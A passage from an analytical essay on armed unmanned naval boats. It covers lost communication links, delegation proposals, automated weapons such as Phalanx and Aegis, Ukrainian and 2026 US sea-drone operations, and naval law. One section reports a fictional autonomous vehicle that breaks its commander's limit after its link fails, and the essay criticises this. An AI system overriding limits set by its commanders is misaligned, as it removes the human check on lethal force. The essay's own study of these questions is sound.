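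### Jamming, distance and water

A supervisor's veto depends on the link to the boat. An opponent can jam that link by transmitting noise that drowns out the signal at the receiver. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance, so the signal from a jammer 2 kilometres from the boat arrives 100 times stronger than the signal from an equally powerful transmitter on a ship 20 kilometres away. Directional antennas and signals that hop between frequencies reduce this advantage but don't eliminate it.

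The two directions of a link can also fail separately. If the opponent jams the boat's receiver, the supervisor may still see the boat's pictures but can't send it orders. If the opponent jams the ship's receiver instead, the supervisor can send orders but can't see what she is ordering the boat to shoot.

Distance mostly limits how much data gets through. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to a high communications satellite and down again, which hardly matters here. But if jamming left only a slow backup channel carrying 2,400 bits a second, a compressed picture of 100 kilobytes would take about 333 seconds to arrive, and the boat at 30 knots would come within 500 metres in 328 seconds. The same channel could carry the words "hostile, 94%" almost at once. A poor link therefore tends to leave the supervisor with the machine's conclusion but without the evidence she would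 need to question it. Navies would face this problem often across the 5,000 nautical miles that Caudle described.

Communication is harder underwater. Most radio waves penetrate only a short way into seawater, so a submerged unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) communicates by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. A question and its answer take more than 13 seconds over a distance of 10 kilometres. Sending the same picture at 1,000 bits a second would take over 13 minutes and would help an enemy find the vehicle. A UUV can come up and raise an antenna, but this makes it less concealed. For most of its mission, a person can supervise it only through the orders it was given before it left.

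The effect of losing the link also depends on how a person controls the weapon. If a person must approve each shot, a jammed boat can't fire. If the boat fires unless a person objects (a human "on the loop"), an enemy can jam the link so that the person can't stop it from firing, which puts the human "out of the loop".

### What a boat does when the link fails

*Lost-link behaviour* is what designers and commanders have programmed a vessel to do when it can't reach its operator. They first have to decide how long a dropout must last to count as a lost link. A vessel that reacts to a five-second dropout will keep abandoning its task in bad weather, while one that waits ten minutes may travel several miles on old orders.

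| Behaviour | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The navy probably gets the boat back | The enemy can clear a patrol line with a jammer, or follow the boat to its base or mother ship |
| Hold position | The operator knows where to look for it | The boat is easy to capture and may obstruct traffic |
| Continue watching | The boat keeps collecting information | Its reports arrive late, and someone may act on them as if they were fresh |
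| Continue an approved attack | Jamming doesn't save the target | Nobody can call off the attack if the facts change |

Returning and holding position also require the boat to know where it is, and an opponent who jams the radio may well send false GPS signals too. Continuing to watch is often the best default for an ISR vessel, so long as it stamps each report with the time of the observation, because old information can cause harm, as it did at Minab.

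Continuing an attack after communications are lost can be defended because a person has chosen the target, provided the boat is still attacking that target. If it has tracked the target without a break, it probably is. If it has lost the target for ten minutes, a vessel moving at 15 knots could be anywhere within 4.6 kilometres of its last position, an area of about 67 square kilometres. With one small vessel for every five square kilometres, that area would contain about 13 others. The boat would have to identify its target again, and so make the decision that the person's approval was supposed to settle.

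### Does a lost link justify delegation?

Advocates of delegation argue that if a navy insists on human approval, an enemy can jam the link and stop every armed boat in the area from firing when the navy needs them most. Hepworth and colleagues argue similarly that a constant, high-capacity connection is a weakness an opponent can attack, and that machines with authority to decide locally are more resilient.

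That is a good reason for a navy to want boats that can fight without a link, but it isn't evidence that the boats can identify targets. The link fails just when the machine's own information is likely to be at its worst, since the opponent who is jamming it may also be using decoys and false positions. The lost link removes the check at the moment when the machine most needs checking. (Jamming does make it more likely that someone hostile is about, but it doesn't identify which boat is his.)

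Most links are lost for reasons unrelated to an enemy, such as salt in a connector or a headland blocking the signal. If a boat gets more authority to fire when it loses its link, a corroded connector can give it that authority.

A lost link is a better reason to withhold a boat's authority to attack new targets than to grant it. The argument for delegation is stronger when a person approved the attack before the link failed and the boat has never lost sight of the target. In a jammed area, a boat that can't fire at new targets can still scout, act as a decoy or get in an attacker's way. With or without jamming, a navy that needs more than this from its boats has to show that they can identify targets well enough alone.

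### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing the goal of "meaningful human control" with *meaningful human command*. They base it on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates the purpose and limits of an operation but leave the method to them. The commander would give a machine the same kind of orders and let it work out how to carry them out, which suits a boat that may lose its communications link. The term "meaningful human command" comes from an earlier proposal by Kate Devitt, who compared such orders to the instructions patients leave about their medical care in case they can't be consulted.

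Much of the case rests on a fictional story about an unarmed ground vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers its commander three routes, and he picks one that is partly hidden from the enemy. He tells it to put concealment before speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to notify him, but the message fails, and it takes the detour anyway. Partway through, the commander learns of this and approves.

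Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is, since the soldier needs surgery and 7% is close to 5%. But the ambulance stopped observing the limit as soon as the link failed. An armed machine might be ordered to protect a convoy but not to fire outside a marked area. If a suspicious boat stops 200 metres beyond the line, a machine that puts its commander's purpose above his limits may fire, and approval afterwards cannot undo the harm to the people on the boat. For weapons, some limits must hold even when breaking them seems to serve the mission.

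Their proposal also depends on communication more than their argument against constant control suggests. They list "communication, communication, and communication" among its requirements, because the commander must understand what the machine can do and check that it has understood the order. Much of this can happen before the mission, but the order must still be written in a form the machine can use. A lieutenant would understand "Stop hostile boats from approaching the convoy", but a machine could follow that order only if it had a way to identify which boats are hostile.

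Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, doesn't carry over to machines, but they think a commander's confidence in a certified machine can replace it within set limits. That may be enough for moving supplies. But a certificate covers only the situations that someone thought to test, while a human subordinate whose orders don't cover a situation still has training, conscience and fear of a court martial to guide him.

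### Humans as handlers

Wood compares an opaque AI system to a military dog, whose handler can't see into its mind but has learned from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. He proposes that handlers work with a system from its training onward, seeing the data it learns from, trying to trick it, going with it on operations and helping with repairs afterwards. In the field, a handler who thought the system was likely to make a mistake would be responsible for refusing to use it.

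Experience with a particular system has an advantage over a certificate. A handler who has watched a classifier mistake wakes for boats will be suspicious when it reports three contacts in choppy water, and that extra knowledge makes her veto a meaningful check. The aircraft experiments slightly support this, because respondents with the most AI background were less easily swayed, but general knowledge of AI is not the same as knowing one system well.

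People learn about frequent failures through familiarity. A dog handler gets feedback every day, but the handler of an armed boat might see thousands of correct identifications and never see the mistaken one that would kill a fishing crew, so she would have little basis for her gut feeling about that case. The *Vincennes* crew also knew their equipment and were sure of what they were seeing. Wood himself warns that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in a new environment, which is a serious limitation for anything that goes to sea.

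Machines also differ from dogs in ways that make the handler's job harder. Wood points out that networked systems can spread one error across many vehicles. Software can also change overnight, and after a major update the handler may no longer know the system she trained with. A navy that expects to have thousands of small boats cannot easily give each one a long-term human partner, although one handler might look after many boats running the same software.

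Handlers may also grow too fond of their machines. Wood cites a news story about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software, which the navy could move from hull to hull, so that the handler keeps the same partner if a boat is lost. He describes his approach as a sketch and leaves the details to later work with policymakers and military professionals.

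Wood holds the handler responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is for a dog. But a dog handler is usually close enough to call the dog back if a child appears. The handler of an unmanned boat can't call it back once it has lost its communications link, so she must decide before it leaves whether to send it out armed and what orders to give it.

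## Engagements navies have already given to machines

Navies already let machines engage targets. They have handed the last steps of the detect-to-engage sequence to mines, torpedoes, missiles and the guns that defend ships. They have long accepted that a sea mine operates on fixed settings and that nobody can recall it once it is laid. The armed unmanned boats of recent years look far more like robots than these weapons do, but people have chosen the boats' targets and, where the method of control is known, have mostly steered them too.

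### Mines

The oldest type of mine floats on a cable and explodes when a hull strikes it. An *influence mine* usually lies on the seabed and reacts to a ship's magnetic field, noise or the change in water pressure as it passes. The people who lay it can set it to ignore small vessels, to let the first few ships go by so that a minesweeper finds nothing, and to shut down after a certain date. Once laid, the mine detects a ship, classifies it very crudely and fires without human involvement.

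A naval mine can't distinguish a neutral freighter from an enemy one of the same size, so the chance that its victim is hostile equals the hostile share of the traffic. Reaching the 95.2% threshold for firing would require 20 hostile ships for every innocent one. In the strait with two hostile boats among 1,000 vessels, the chance would be 0.2%.

A navy that lays mines therefore has to control who sails over them, with warnings, charts and patrols, and international law has rules about this. These controls can fail to protect even the navy's own side. In July 1942, bad visibility and a navigation error led part of the Allied convoy QP 13 into a British minefield off Iceland, where the mines worked as designed and sank the minesweeper HMS *Niger* and several merchant ships. Mines also stay active after the traffic has changed. In December 2023, a mine in the Black Sea damaged a Panama-flagged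 bulk carrier on its way to load Ukrainian grain and injured two of its crew.

The US Navy's CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo"), in service from about 1979 until the early 2000s, went further. It was a capsule moored in deep water with a Mark 46 torpedo inside. It listened for passing vessels, ignored those that sounded like surface ships and, when a submarine came close enough, released the torpedo, which then hunted with its own sonar. No person was involved between the laying of the mine and the explosion, so the human was out of the loop and CAPTOR fits today's American definition of an autonomous weapon system.

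Hardly anyone operates a civilian submarine in the deep ocean, so if CAPTOR's software correctly classified a contact as a submarine, the contact was almost certainly a warship. No armed patrol boat will have that advantage. Public descriptions do not make clear how well CAPTOR could distinguish a Soviet submarine from an American or British one, so the sensible place to lay it was in water that friendly submarines had orders to avoid. The Navy never used CAPTOR in combat, so there is no wartime record of its mistakes.

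### Weapons that find the target again

With a homing torpedo or an anti-ship missile, a person picks the target and launches the weapon, but the weapon has to find the target again by itself. A missile flying at 240 metres a second takes about seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and in that time a ship doing 25 knots moves more than five kilometres. So the missile flies to where the ship ought to be, switches on a small radar and picks one of the echoes by a rule such as "the largest" or "the nearest to the predicted position". Some newer missiles compare an infrared picture with stored shapes of ships. In a 2013 test off California, an early version of the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile lost contact with its operators, as planned, and then picked out its target from three ships.

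This still counts as semi-autonomous because the operator has selected a group of targets and the weapon chooses only among them. The weakness is that ships outside the group can also be in the search area.

In December 1988, during an exercise near Hawaii, an aircraft from the carrier *Constellation* fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile with a dummy warhead at a target vessel. The Navy had published a warning to shipping, but the Indian merchant ship *Jagvivek* had left port before receiving it and strayed into the range. The missile locked on to *Jagvivek* and killed one of the crew. The people involved had relied on closing the area beforehand, and the missile could not detect that another ship had entered it.

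An enemy's decoys can have the same effect. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine pilots fired Exocet missiles at what they took for a British aircraft carrier. British warships put up clouds of *chaff*, metallic strips that give a large radar echo. On the usual account, the chaff drew the missiles away from the warships, and the missiles then homed in on the next target their radar detected, the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*. Twelve men died in the attack.

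Torpedoes that home on sound can also turn on the ship that fired them, because it makes noise too. In 1943 the German navy introduced a torpedo that steered toward the sound of propellers, and ordered its submarines to dive deep and go quiet as soon as they had fired. Designers of anti-submarine torpedoes commonly set a minimum depth so that the weapon won't climb toward a surface ship. Both measures limit where the torpedo can do harm without making it better at distinguishing targets from other vessels.

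Some submarine torpedoes trail a thin wire through which an operator can steer them. If the wire breaks, the torpedo normally continues and searches on its own. Navies have accepted this lost-link behaviour for decades, but it is easier to accept in a torpedo, which runs out of fuel within minutes, than in an unmanned boat that may have fuel for weeks.

### Guns and missiles that defend the ship

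Phalanx is the clearest case of a navy letting a machine run nearly the whole detect-to-engage sequence on a crewed ship. This radar-guided gun fires up to 75 rounds a second at missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. In automatic mode it searches, detects, tracks, checks each contact against a few criteria, fires, corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets on radar, and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. The criteria are mostly about motion, such as whether the contact is approaching, is moving at a plausible speed for a threat, and could still turn and hit the ship. Phalanx doesn't interrogate contacts to find out whether they are friendly.

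In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun in the Red Sea to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away. The gun is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, and a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that in five seconds. If a sailor took four of those seconds to approve the shot, the missile would be 300 metres away when the gun opened fire. People decide beforehand whether to switch the gun to automatic. Crews keep it on hold when friendly aircraft are close, and someone can stop it firing.

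Four accidents show how this arrangement goes wrong:

- In February 1983, USS *Antrim* fired at a target drone in an exercise. The gun hit the drone, but the wreckage skipped off the water into the ship and killed a civilian instructor.
- In October 1989, USS *El Paso* also hit its drone. As the drone fell, the gun engaged it again, and rounds struck the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer.
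- In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* fired chaff when an Iraqi missile approached. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS *Jarrett*, in an automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit *Missouri*. (A British destroyer shot down the missile.)
- In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for it west of Hawaii. Both of the aircraft's crew ejected safely.

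Only the last two involved the wrong target. *Jarrett*'s gun fired at a friendly decoy. In the *Yūgiri* case, the gun locked on to the aircraft instead of the target, or perhaps tracked the target first and then followed the cable up to the aircraft. But investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered it to fire before the aircraft was out of range. The human in the loop knew which object was the aircraft, but the gun could not distinguish it from the target, and his order was safe only if it did not need to.

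The other two accidents resulted from the positions of the ships. The gun's effective range is 1.5 kilometres, but its bullets can fly more than five, and *Missouri* was two or three miles (roughly three to five kilometres) from *Jarrett*. Because a weapon can kill people outside the area in which it is effective, a commander who delegates firing has to clear the larger area.

These accidents caused two deaths and the loss of an aircraft, but a missile can do far more harm. When Iraqi missiles hit USS *Stark* in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, its Phalanx was on standby. The Israeli corvette *Hanit* had its automatic defences off in July 2006 when a missile fired from Lebanon killed four of its crew. Nobody can be sure that these defences would have stopped the missiles if they had been on. The comparison is also a little unfair to the crews, who had reasons for leaving them off, including, in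 *Hanit*'s case, the number of friendly aircraft nearby.

The Aegis combat system applies the same idea over a much greater distance. It has several modes, ranging from fully manual to Auto-Special, the most automatic. The crew writes rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine. A rule might cover any contact that approaches from a certain direction, below a certain height and above a certain speed, without returning a friendly signal. In Auto-Special, the ship launches missiles at a contact that fits the rule unless somebody objects, and the crew can block all launches with a key-operated switch.

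These rules are an unusually good form of delegation because people can read them. An officer can work out whether an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas would fit a rule, but nobody can do that by inspecting the inside of an image classifier. However, a rule covers only the cases its writers thought of, and Aegis missiles have enough range to hit airliners, so crews reserve the automatic modes for heavy attacks. The best-known Aegis disasters came from human decisions. The *Vincennes* crew was operating the system manually when it fired on an airliner, and in December 2024 the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile. These cases don't show that the automatic modes are safer, because crews have used them far less.

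### What takes the place of identification

Defenders of these weapons usually offer four reasons for accepting them: there is little time, the weapon covers a small area, the target is easy to recognise, and a crew is close by. Phalanx meets all four conditions. A homing missile has a short and confined search but no crew nearby, and a minefield has only the confined area. The conditions therefore look more like alternatives than a checklist that every accepted weapon has passed, and a weapon that meets fewer of them depends more heavily on those it does meet. *Jagvivek* was hit inside a weapon's closed area because the closure was nearly the only thing protecting the ship.

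What the cases have in common is that the machine didn't have to work out whose vessel it was looking at, or what that vessel was there to do. A mine relies on place and a homing missile on the person who chose the ship. Phalanx relies on behaviour, which is good evidence in its case because friendly ships and fishing boats don't fly at a warship at 300 metres a second. (Friendly aircraft sometimes nearly do, hence the trouble.)

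A later version of Phalanx provides a test of this explanation. It can also fire at small boats, and for that job the designers added an infrared camera so that an operator can see and identify the target. The gun, radar and crew are much the same, but speed and course are no longer enough to establish the target's intent.

Navies may accept some of these weapons mainly because the weapons are old. Mines were in use long before anyone worried about autonomous weapons. Most countries have since banned anti-personnel land mines, largely because they couldn't distinguish a soldier from a child. Naval mines can't distinguish a frigate from a ferry of similar size either. Existing practice shows that delegating some engagements to machines is possible and tolerated, but a person who thinks machine killing is wrong can reasonably answer that navies should never have started.

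### Ukraine's boats in the Black Sea

Ukraine's explosive boats have sunk or damaged more warships than any other unmanned vessels. They first attacked the Russian base at Sevastopol in October 2022, and in early 2024 they sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Caesar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov* within five weeks. Attacks of this kind forced much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet to move away from Crimea (gCaptain, 2026).

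In the documented method, a distant operator steers these boats by remote control, using camera pictures sent over a satellite link, often into a hole that an earlier boat has just made. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) likewise credits Ukraine with developing "over-the-horizon control", along with purpose-built hulls and swarming tactics. A swarm in this sense can be several boats, each with its own operator. Writers still often call these boats autonomous. The Aviationist (2026), for example, describes how "relatively inexpensive autonomous boats" threatened much larger ships.

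The weakness of this arrangement showed early, in 2022, when boats heading for Sevastopol lost contact near Crimea, where Starlink hadn't provided satellite coverage, and washed ashore without exploding. The mission failed, but shutting down and drifting is about the safest thing an explosive boat can do when it loses its link. It did, however, give the Russians a boat to study.

Ukraine has since used the boats against aircraft. In December 2024 a Magura V5, a Ukrainian model that had already sunk several Russian warships, became the first sea drone to destroy an aircraft when it shot down a Russian helicopter, according to Khaleej Times' *Five key facts on sea drones after US helicopter rescue* (2026). In May 2025 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that larger Maguras had shot down two Su-30 fighters near the port of Novorossiysk, though Russia hasn't confirmed this. The boats used heat-seeking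 missiles designed for fighter aircraft.

Here the operator delegates the flight of the missile. A heat-seeking missile locks on to a heat source and follows it, and the operator has little or no control after launch. People still had to find the aircraft, decide that it was Russian and fire. The setting made this easier, because civilian airliners have avoided that airspace since 2022 and the aircraft had often come out to hunt the boats. An operator who sees a helicopter circling his boat and shooting at it has better evidence of hostile intent than a frigate's crew usually gets.

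In October 2025 Ukraine's security service showed journalists a new version of another boat, the Sea Baby, which a crew operates from a van. The service advertised AI that would help to tell friend from foe, but published nothing about how often it gets this wrong. Ukraine's flying drones may show what comes next at sea. Some carry software that steers them over the last few hundred metres after a pilot has picked the target, so jamming near the target doesn't stop them. Like a homing missile, such a drone can be fooled by decoys or hit bystanders, but the pilot still identifies the target.

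Other boats in the region have received less study. The Houthi attack on the Saudi frigate *Al-Madinah* in 2017 killed two of its crew, according to The Maritime Executive. Iran used sea drones against oil tankers at least twice in the first month of the 2026 war, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. At that point there was no sign that the United States had used unmanned vessels for attacks.

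### Three boats at Bandar Abbas

On 12 July 2026, U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, struck dozens of targets in Iran with aircraft, ships and aerial drones. It also used one-way attack sea drones "for the first time", according to its announcement that day (CENTCOM, 2026). The next day, CENTCOM added in the caption to a 24-second video, *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026), that three Corsair boats had hit the port at Bandar Abbas Naval Base.

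The Corsair, a 24-foot boat made by the Texas company Saronic, can carry 1,000 pounds of sensors or explosives for more than 1,000 nautical miles and reach about 35 knots. The Aviationist describes overhead footage of the boats coming in and onboard footage from one of them as it nears a pier, where a Ghadir-class midget submarine sits on a gantry. The video ends at the explosions, so it doesn't show how much damage they did. Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026) points out that the submarine was missing its conning tower and was probably not in working order.

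CENTCOM's two published statements name the boats, the place and the purpose, which was to make it harder for Iran to attack merchant shipping. They contain nothing about how the boats found their way or who was controlling them. The press filled the gap in different ways:

| Source | Account of the boats' autonomy |
|---|---|
| CENTCOM | None given |
| The Aviationist | Three vessels "independently approaching" the base |
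| New Atlas | Approach from different directions "under autonomous control" |
| gCaptain | First combat use of "autonomous maritime systems"; the Corsair can run by itself or under remote supervision |
| Anadolu Agency | The design works "with limited human intervention" |
| Naval News | Approach "at different angles"; no claim about control |

New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) attributes its account of the strike to CENTCOM, but neither published statement supports it. The comments from gCaptain and Anadolu Agency describe what the boat can do, not what it did that day. Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* (2026) stays closest to what the video shows. Three boats arriving from different angles could be following one computer's plan, or three people could be steering them.

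At least one Corsair must have had a working outbound link, because its onboard footage survived the explosion that destroyed the boat. Somebody could therefore have been watching live. At 35 knots the boat covers the last kilometre in about 55 seconds, which is long enough for a person to correct the course or call off the attack, provided the link also carried commands to the boat. The footage doesn't establish that anyone was watching or intervened.

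But even if the boats steered themselves from launch to impact, the strike would be weak evidence about delegated engagement. The pier was a fixed target. People had selected it, decided to attack it and chosen the weapon, so the boats only had to navigate to a known place and explode, much as a cruise missile does. They didn't have to detect a contact, identify it or decide whether to attack it. People can make serious mistakes when choosing a fixed target, as at Minab, but the boats' autonomy doesn't affect that risk.

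CENTCOM's phrase "a submarine and ship maintenance facility" leaves a little room for doubt, because it can mean either a facility that maintains both or a submarine plus a facility. Forces News' *US deploys sea drones to attack an Iranian naval base* reads it the second way. If planners wanted to hit the submarine in particular, a person or a machine had to find it on the day, although a submarine hanging from a gantry isn't hard to find.

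Reports also conflict about who ran the operation. Forces News and New Atlas credit Task Force 59, the US Navy's unit for unmanned systems in the Middle East. According to The Aviationist and The Maritime Executive, a defence official told USNI News that CENTCOM, not the task force or the Navy, carried it out directly. The disagreement may matter because no officer can answer for a strike until it is clear who was in charge of it.

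The Iranians put up little resistance. The boats got deep into the base in daylight, which The Maritime Executive took as a sign that American attacks had already left it open to surface vessels. Forces News judged that the approach route would have been easy to defend. The strike is therefore weak evidence of how the boats would cope with heavy jamming, decoys or a harbour crowded with uninvolved vessels. Inside Unmanned Systems puts their likely cost at $1 million to $1.2 million each. That is cheaper than a Tomahawk missile but many times the price of a guided bomb, which an aircraft could probably have dropped at little risk. The strike may have been intended partly to test the boats in combat.

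CENTCOM called this the first American use of sea drones in combat, but Inside Unmanned Systems found a much earlier one. On 15 August 1944, during the landings in southern France, the US Navy sent in 54 radio-controlled landing craft, each carrying four tons of TNT, to blow up obstacles off the beaches. Operators on 27 control vessels guided them. At one group of beaches the craft cleared the way, though one exploded near an American submarine chaser and caused heavy casualties. At another, most of them malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that had turned toward friendly ships. These targets were also fixed and chosen beforehand, and the failures were in the steering and the radio link. An explosive boat that goes out of control endangers anyone nearby, even if no decisions have been delegated to it.

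### A rescue and an escort

Five weeks before the strike, a Corsair belonging to Task Force 59 rescued the two aviators of a US Army Apache helicopter that had gone down off Oman on 8 June 2026. (President Trump said that Iran had shot it down.) The Corsair picked the aviators up after about two hours and took them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard. TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* quotes Captain Tim Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, as saying that the military used the best asset that was closest and quickest. He said it had practised the scenario, "but not quite necessarily like this".

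New Atlas calls this the first autonomous search-and-rescue mission in history, and DefenseScoop's headline, *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026), also uses the word "autonomous". However, military officials, who were better placed to know, told US media that an operator was piloting the boat remotely, according to The Straits Times' *Drone rescue highlights US Navy’s autonomous push*. TWZ suggests that the boat's ability to spot and follow objects would have helped find the men, which is plausible, but nobody has said that it did.

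Saronic has claimed much more for the Corsair than either event showed. In 2024 it advertised that the vessel could "autonomously identify, track, follow, and intercept targets" even without communications. TWZ reports that human operators are in the loop through a data link. Both can be true if the software can do more than the Navy allows. But "identify" in a company's press release may mean only assigning a contact to a class, and Saronic's release gave no error rates.

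The rescue was a good job for a machine because a mistake could have been corrected. If the boat had gone to a piece of driftwood, it would have lost some minutes, which is serious for two men in the water. Military Times reports that Task Force 59's unmanned boats started out observing the "pattern of life" in the Red Sea, and concludes that their mission now includes strikes. The boats' mission has expanded, but this doesn't show that their software has taken on more of the detect-to-engage sequence at the same pace, since people seem to have kept the important judgements in both operations.

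The vessel that sailed with the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier group in autumn 2026 is harder to classify. It was the Seahawk, a 145-ton, 42-metre prototype built by Leidos, according to a person familiar with the ship quoted by Bloomberg in *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (The Straits Times, 2026). That article dates the group's departure from San Diego to late September, while *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive) gives 8 October. The *Roosevelt*'s crew had already operated the Seahawk in an exercise near Hawaii that year, and a destroyer practised refuelling with it in September.

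Leidos delivered the Seahawk in 2021 unarmed, with surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy hasn't disclosed what it carries now. Hung Cao's remark about "more guns out there" could describe the Seahawk or a hope for later vessels. If it still has its original equipment, the Seahawk does search, detection and tracking, and the ships around it do everything else. If it has missiles, the Navy's 2021 promise that a person would control every launch from its large unmanned vessels may or may not apply to it.

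At the same event, Cao said that the Navy had used unmanned underwater vehicles that summer to clear mines, the oldest autonomous weapon, from the Strait of Hormuz. He thought the Navy could not have cleared them any other way in a contested area. He didn't say which steps the vehicles completed without a person.

### Who did each step

In the table, "machine" means the system completes the step without requesting human input, within limits people set earlier. "Beforehand" means people completed the step before sending the weapon. The table combines some steps to save space.

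| Case | Search, detect and track | Classify | Identify | Decide | Assign weapon and fire | Assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Machine (detects only) | Machine, crudely | Nobody | Machine | Machine | People, later |
| CAPTOR | Machine | Machine | Nobody, or unclear | Machine | Machine | People, later |
| Homing torpedo or anti-ship missile | People, then machine at the end | People, then machine at the end | Beforehand | People | People launch; machine homes | People, later |
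| Phalanx, automatic | Machine | Machine, by motion | Nobody | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Aegis, most automatic mode | Machine | Machine, by rule | Machine, in part | Machine | Machine | Machine and people |
| Ukrainian boats against ships | People, with sensors | People | People | People | People steer | People |
| Ukrainian boats against aircraft | People, with sensors | People | People | People | People launch; machine homes | People |
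| Corsairs at Bandar Abbas | Beforehand | Beforehand | Beforehand | Beforehand | Not disclosed | People, from above |
| Corsair rescue | People; machine's share unknown | Not disclosed | People, probably | People | No weapon | People |
| Seahawk | Machine and people, probably | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Navies have delegated identification less often than any other step. Machines make the decision to fire, the most debated step, in four of the ten rows. Only Aegis has a machine do any of the identifying, and the machine's role is small because a friendly reply is decent evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder.

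In the mine and Phalanx rows, nobody identifies the individual target, and the navy has set up the weapons' use so that, it hopes, nobody needs to. An armed boat patrolling a busy strait can't be used the same way, because the water is full of other people's vessels, a skiff doesn't move like a missile, and no officer picked out the contact before the boat left harbour.

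## Legal responsibility and official policy

The law of naval warfare has no separate rules for armed unmanned boats. A navy that lets a machine fire has the same duties as a frigate captain who gives the order himself, and those duties fall on people. But an officer who sends out an autonomous boat must make most of his judgements before it leaves, while the captain can judge the target when he fires.

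### What the law requires of whoever fires

Much of this law is custom. Treaties from 1907 and 1949 cover parts of it, and many navies also consult the San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement that lawyers and naval officers completed in 1994.

The duty of *distinction* is to attack only military targets. An enemy warship is always one. A merchant ship normally isn't, but it can become one by carrying troops, sailing in convoy with enemy warships or resisting an order to stop. Hospital ships and small coastal fishing boats have special protection, which they lose if they join the fighting. A vessel's legal status can therefore change after the boat hunting it has left port. Real fishing crews keep their protection even when attackers illegally pose as fishermen.

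Under the San Remo Manual, an attacker who doubts whether a protected vessel is helping the enemy must presume that it isn't. The law sets no numerical threshold for doubt. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, so an officer can't prove that a shot was lawful just by producing the system's confidence score.

Once a target is lawful, *proportionality* requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. A commander can tell an unmanned boat beforehand never to fire on a target within a kilometre of a civilian vessel, such as a ferry. But sinking the last missile boat that threatens a convoy brings a greater military advantage than sinking one of twenty, and the number left may change while the unmanned boat is at sea.

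*Precautions* include checking the target, choosing a weapon and a time that reduce the danger to civilians, and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be a mistake. The law requires only what is feasible. A navy that sends out a boat with no communications link probably can't always plead that cancelling wasn't feasible, because choosing a suitable weapon is one of the precautions.

Nobody may attack a crew that has surrendered. A ship can signal surrender by hauling down its flag, showing a white one or stopping its engines. In August 1941 the crew of the German submarine U-570 surrendered to a British aircraft by showing a white cloth. The aircraft couldn't take prisoners, so it and other aircraft kept watch until ships arrived. A classifier trained only to recognise hulls would have missed the white cloth.

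The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 protects the shipwrecked from attack. After each engagement, both sides must take all possible measures to find and collect them. The duty falls on the navy as a whole, so an unmanned boat that can't lift anyone aboard may still help by reporting where the survivors are.

| Duty | What a commander can do before launch | What remains for the moment of firing, or after |
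|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Choose a known warship, or an area without civilian traffic | Establish the status of any contact nobody chose beforehand |
| Proportionality | Set limits on firing near civilian vessels | Compare the harm with the advantage as things then stand |
| Precautions | Choose the weapon, area and hour; gather intelligence | Check again, and cancel if the facts have changed |
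| Surrender | Give the boat a way to recognise it, or a person to ask | Notice the signal and hold fire |
| Shipwrecked | Arrange for a rescue vessel | Search, report and collect; spare people in the water |

A commander can fulfill very few of these duties in advance when the target is an unknown skiff in a strait, but nearly all of them when it is an incoming missile over empty sea, because a missile carries no one who could surrender or drown.

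### The 1907 rules on mines

The Hague Convention of 1907 on automatic contact mines is the closest thing to a treaty on delegated engagement at sea. A drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. A moored mine must become harmless if it breaks loose, and a torpedo if it misses. A navy may not mine an enemy's coast solely to stop commercial shipping. It must take every possible precaution for peaceful ships, and once it stops watching a minefield, it must announce the danger area as soon as military needs allow.

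The treaty puts the burden on the people who lay a mine, through time limits, control and warnings, and does not require the mine to distinguish between ships. The one-hour rule amounts to lost-link behaviour for a weapon with no radio. By analogy, an armed boat that has lost its operator should disarm itself after a set time.

But the 1907 rules are a weak model. Their text covers only contact mines and torpedoes, though naval lawyers generally apply the same principles to influence mines. A navy can almost always claim some purpose besides stopping trade, and it can cite "military needs" to delay a warning for a long time.

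### Can an unmanned vessel be a warship?

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries its markings, is under the command of a commissioned officer and is "manned by a crew" under military discipline. On the traditional view, only warships may attack or stop other ships in war, so a vessel with nobody aboard could lawfully do either only if it counts as having a crew.

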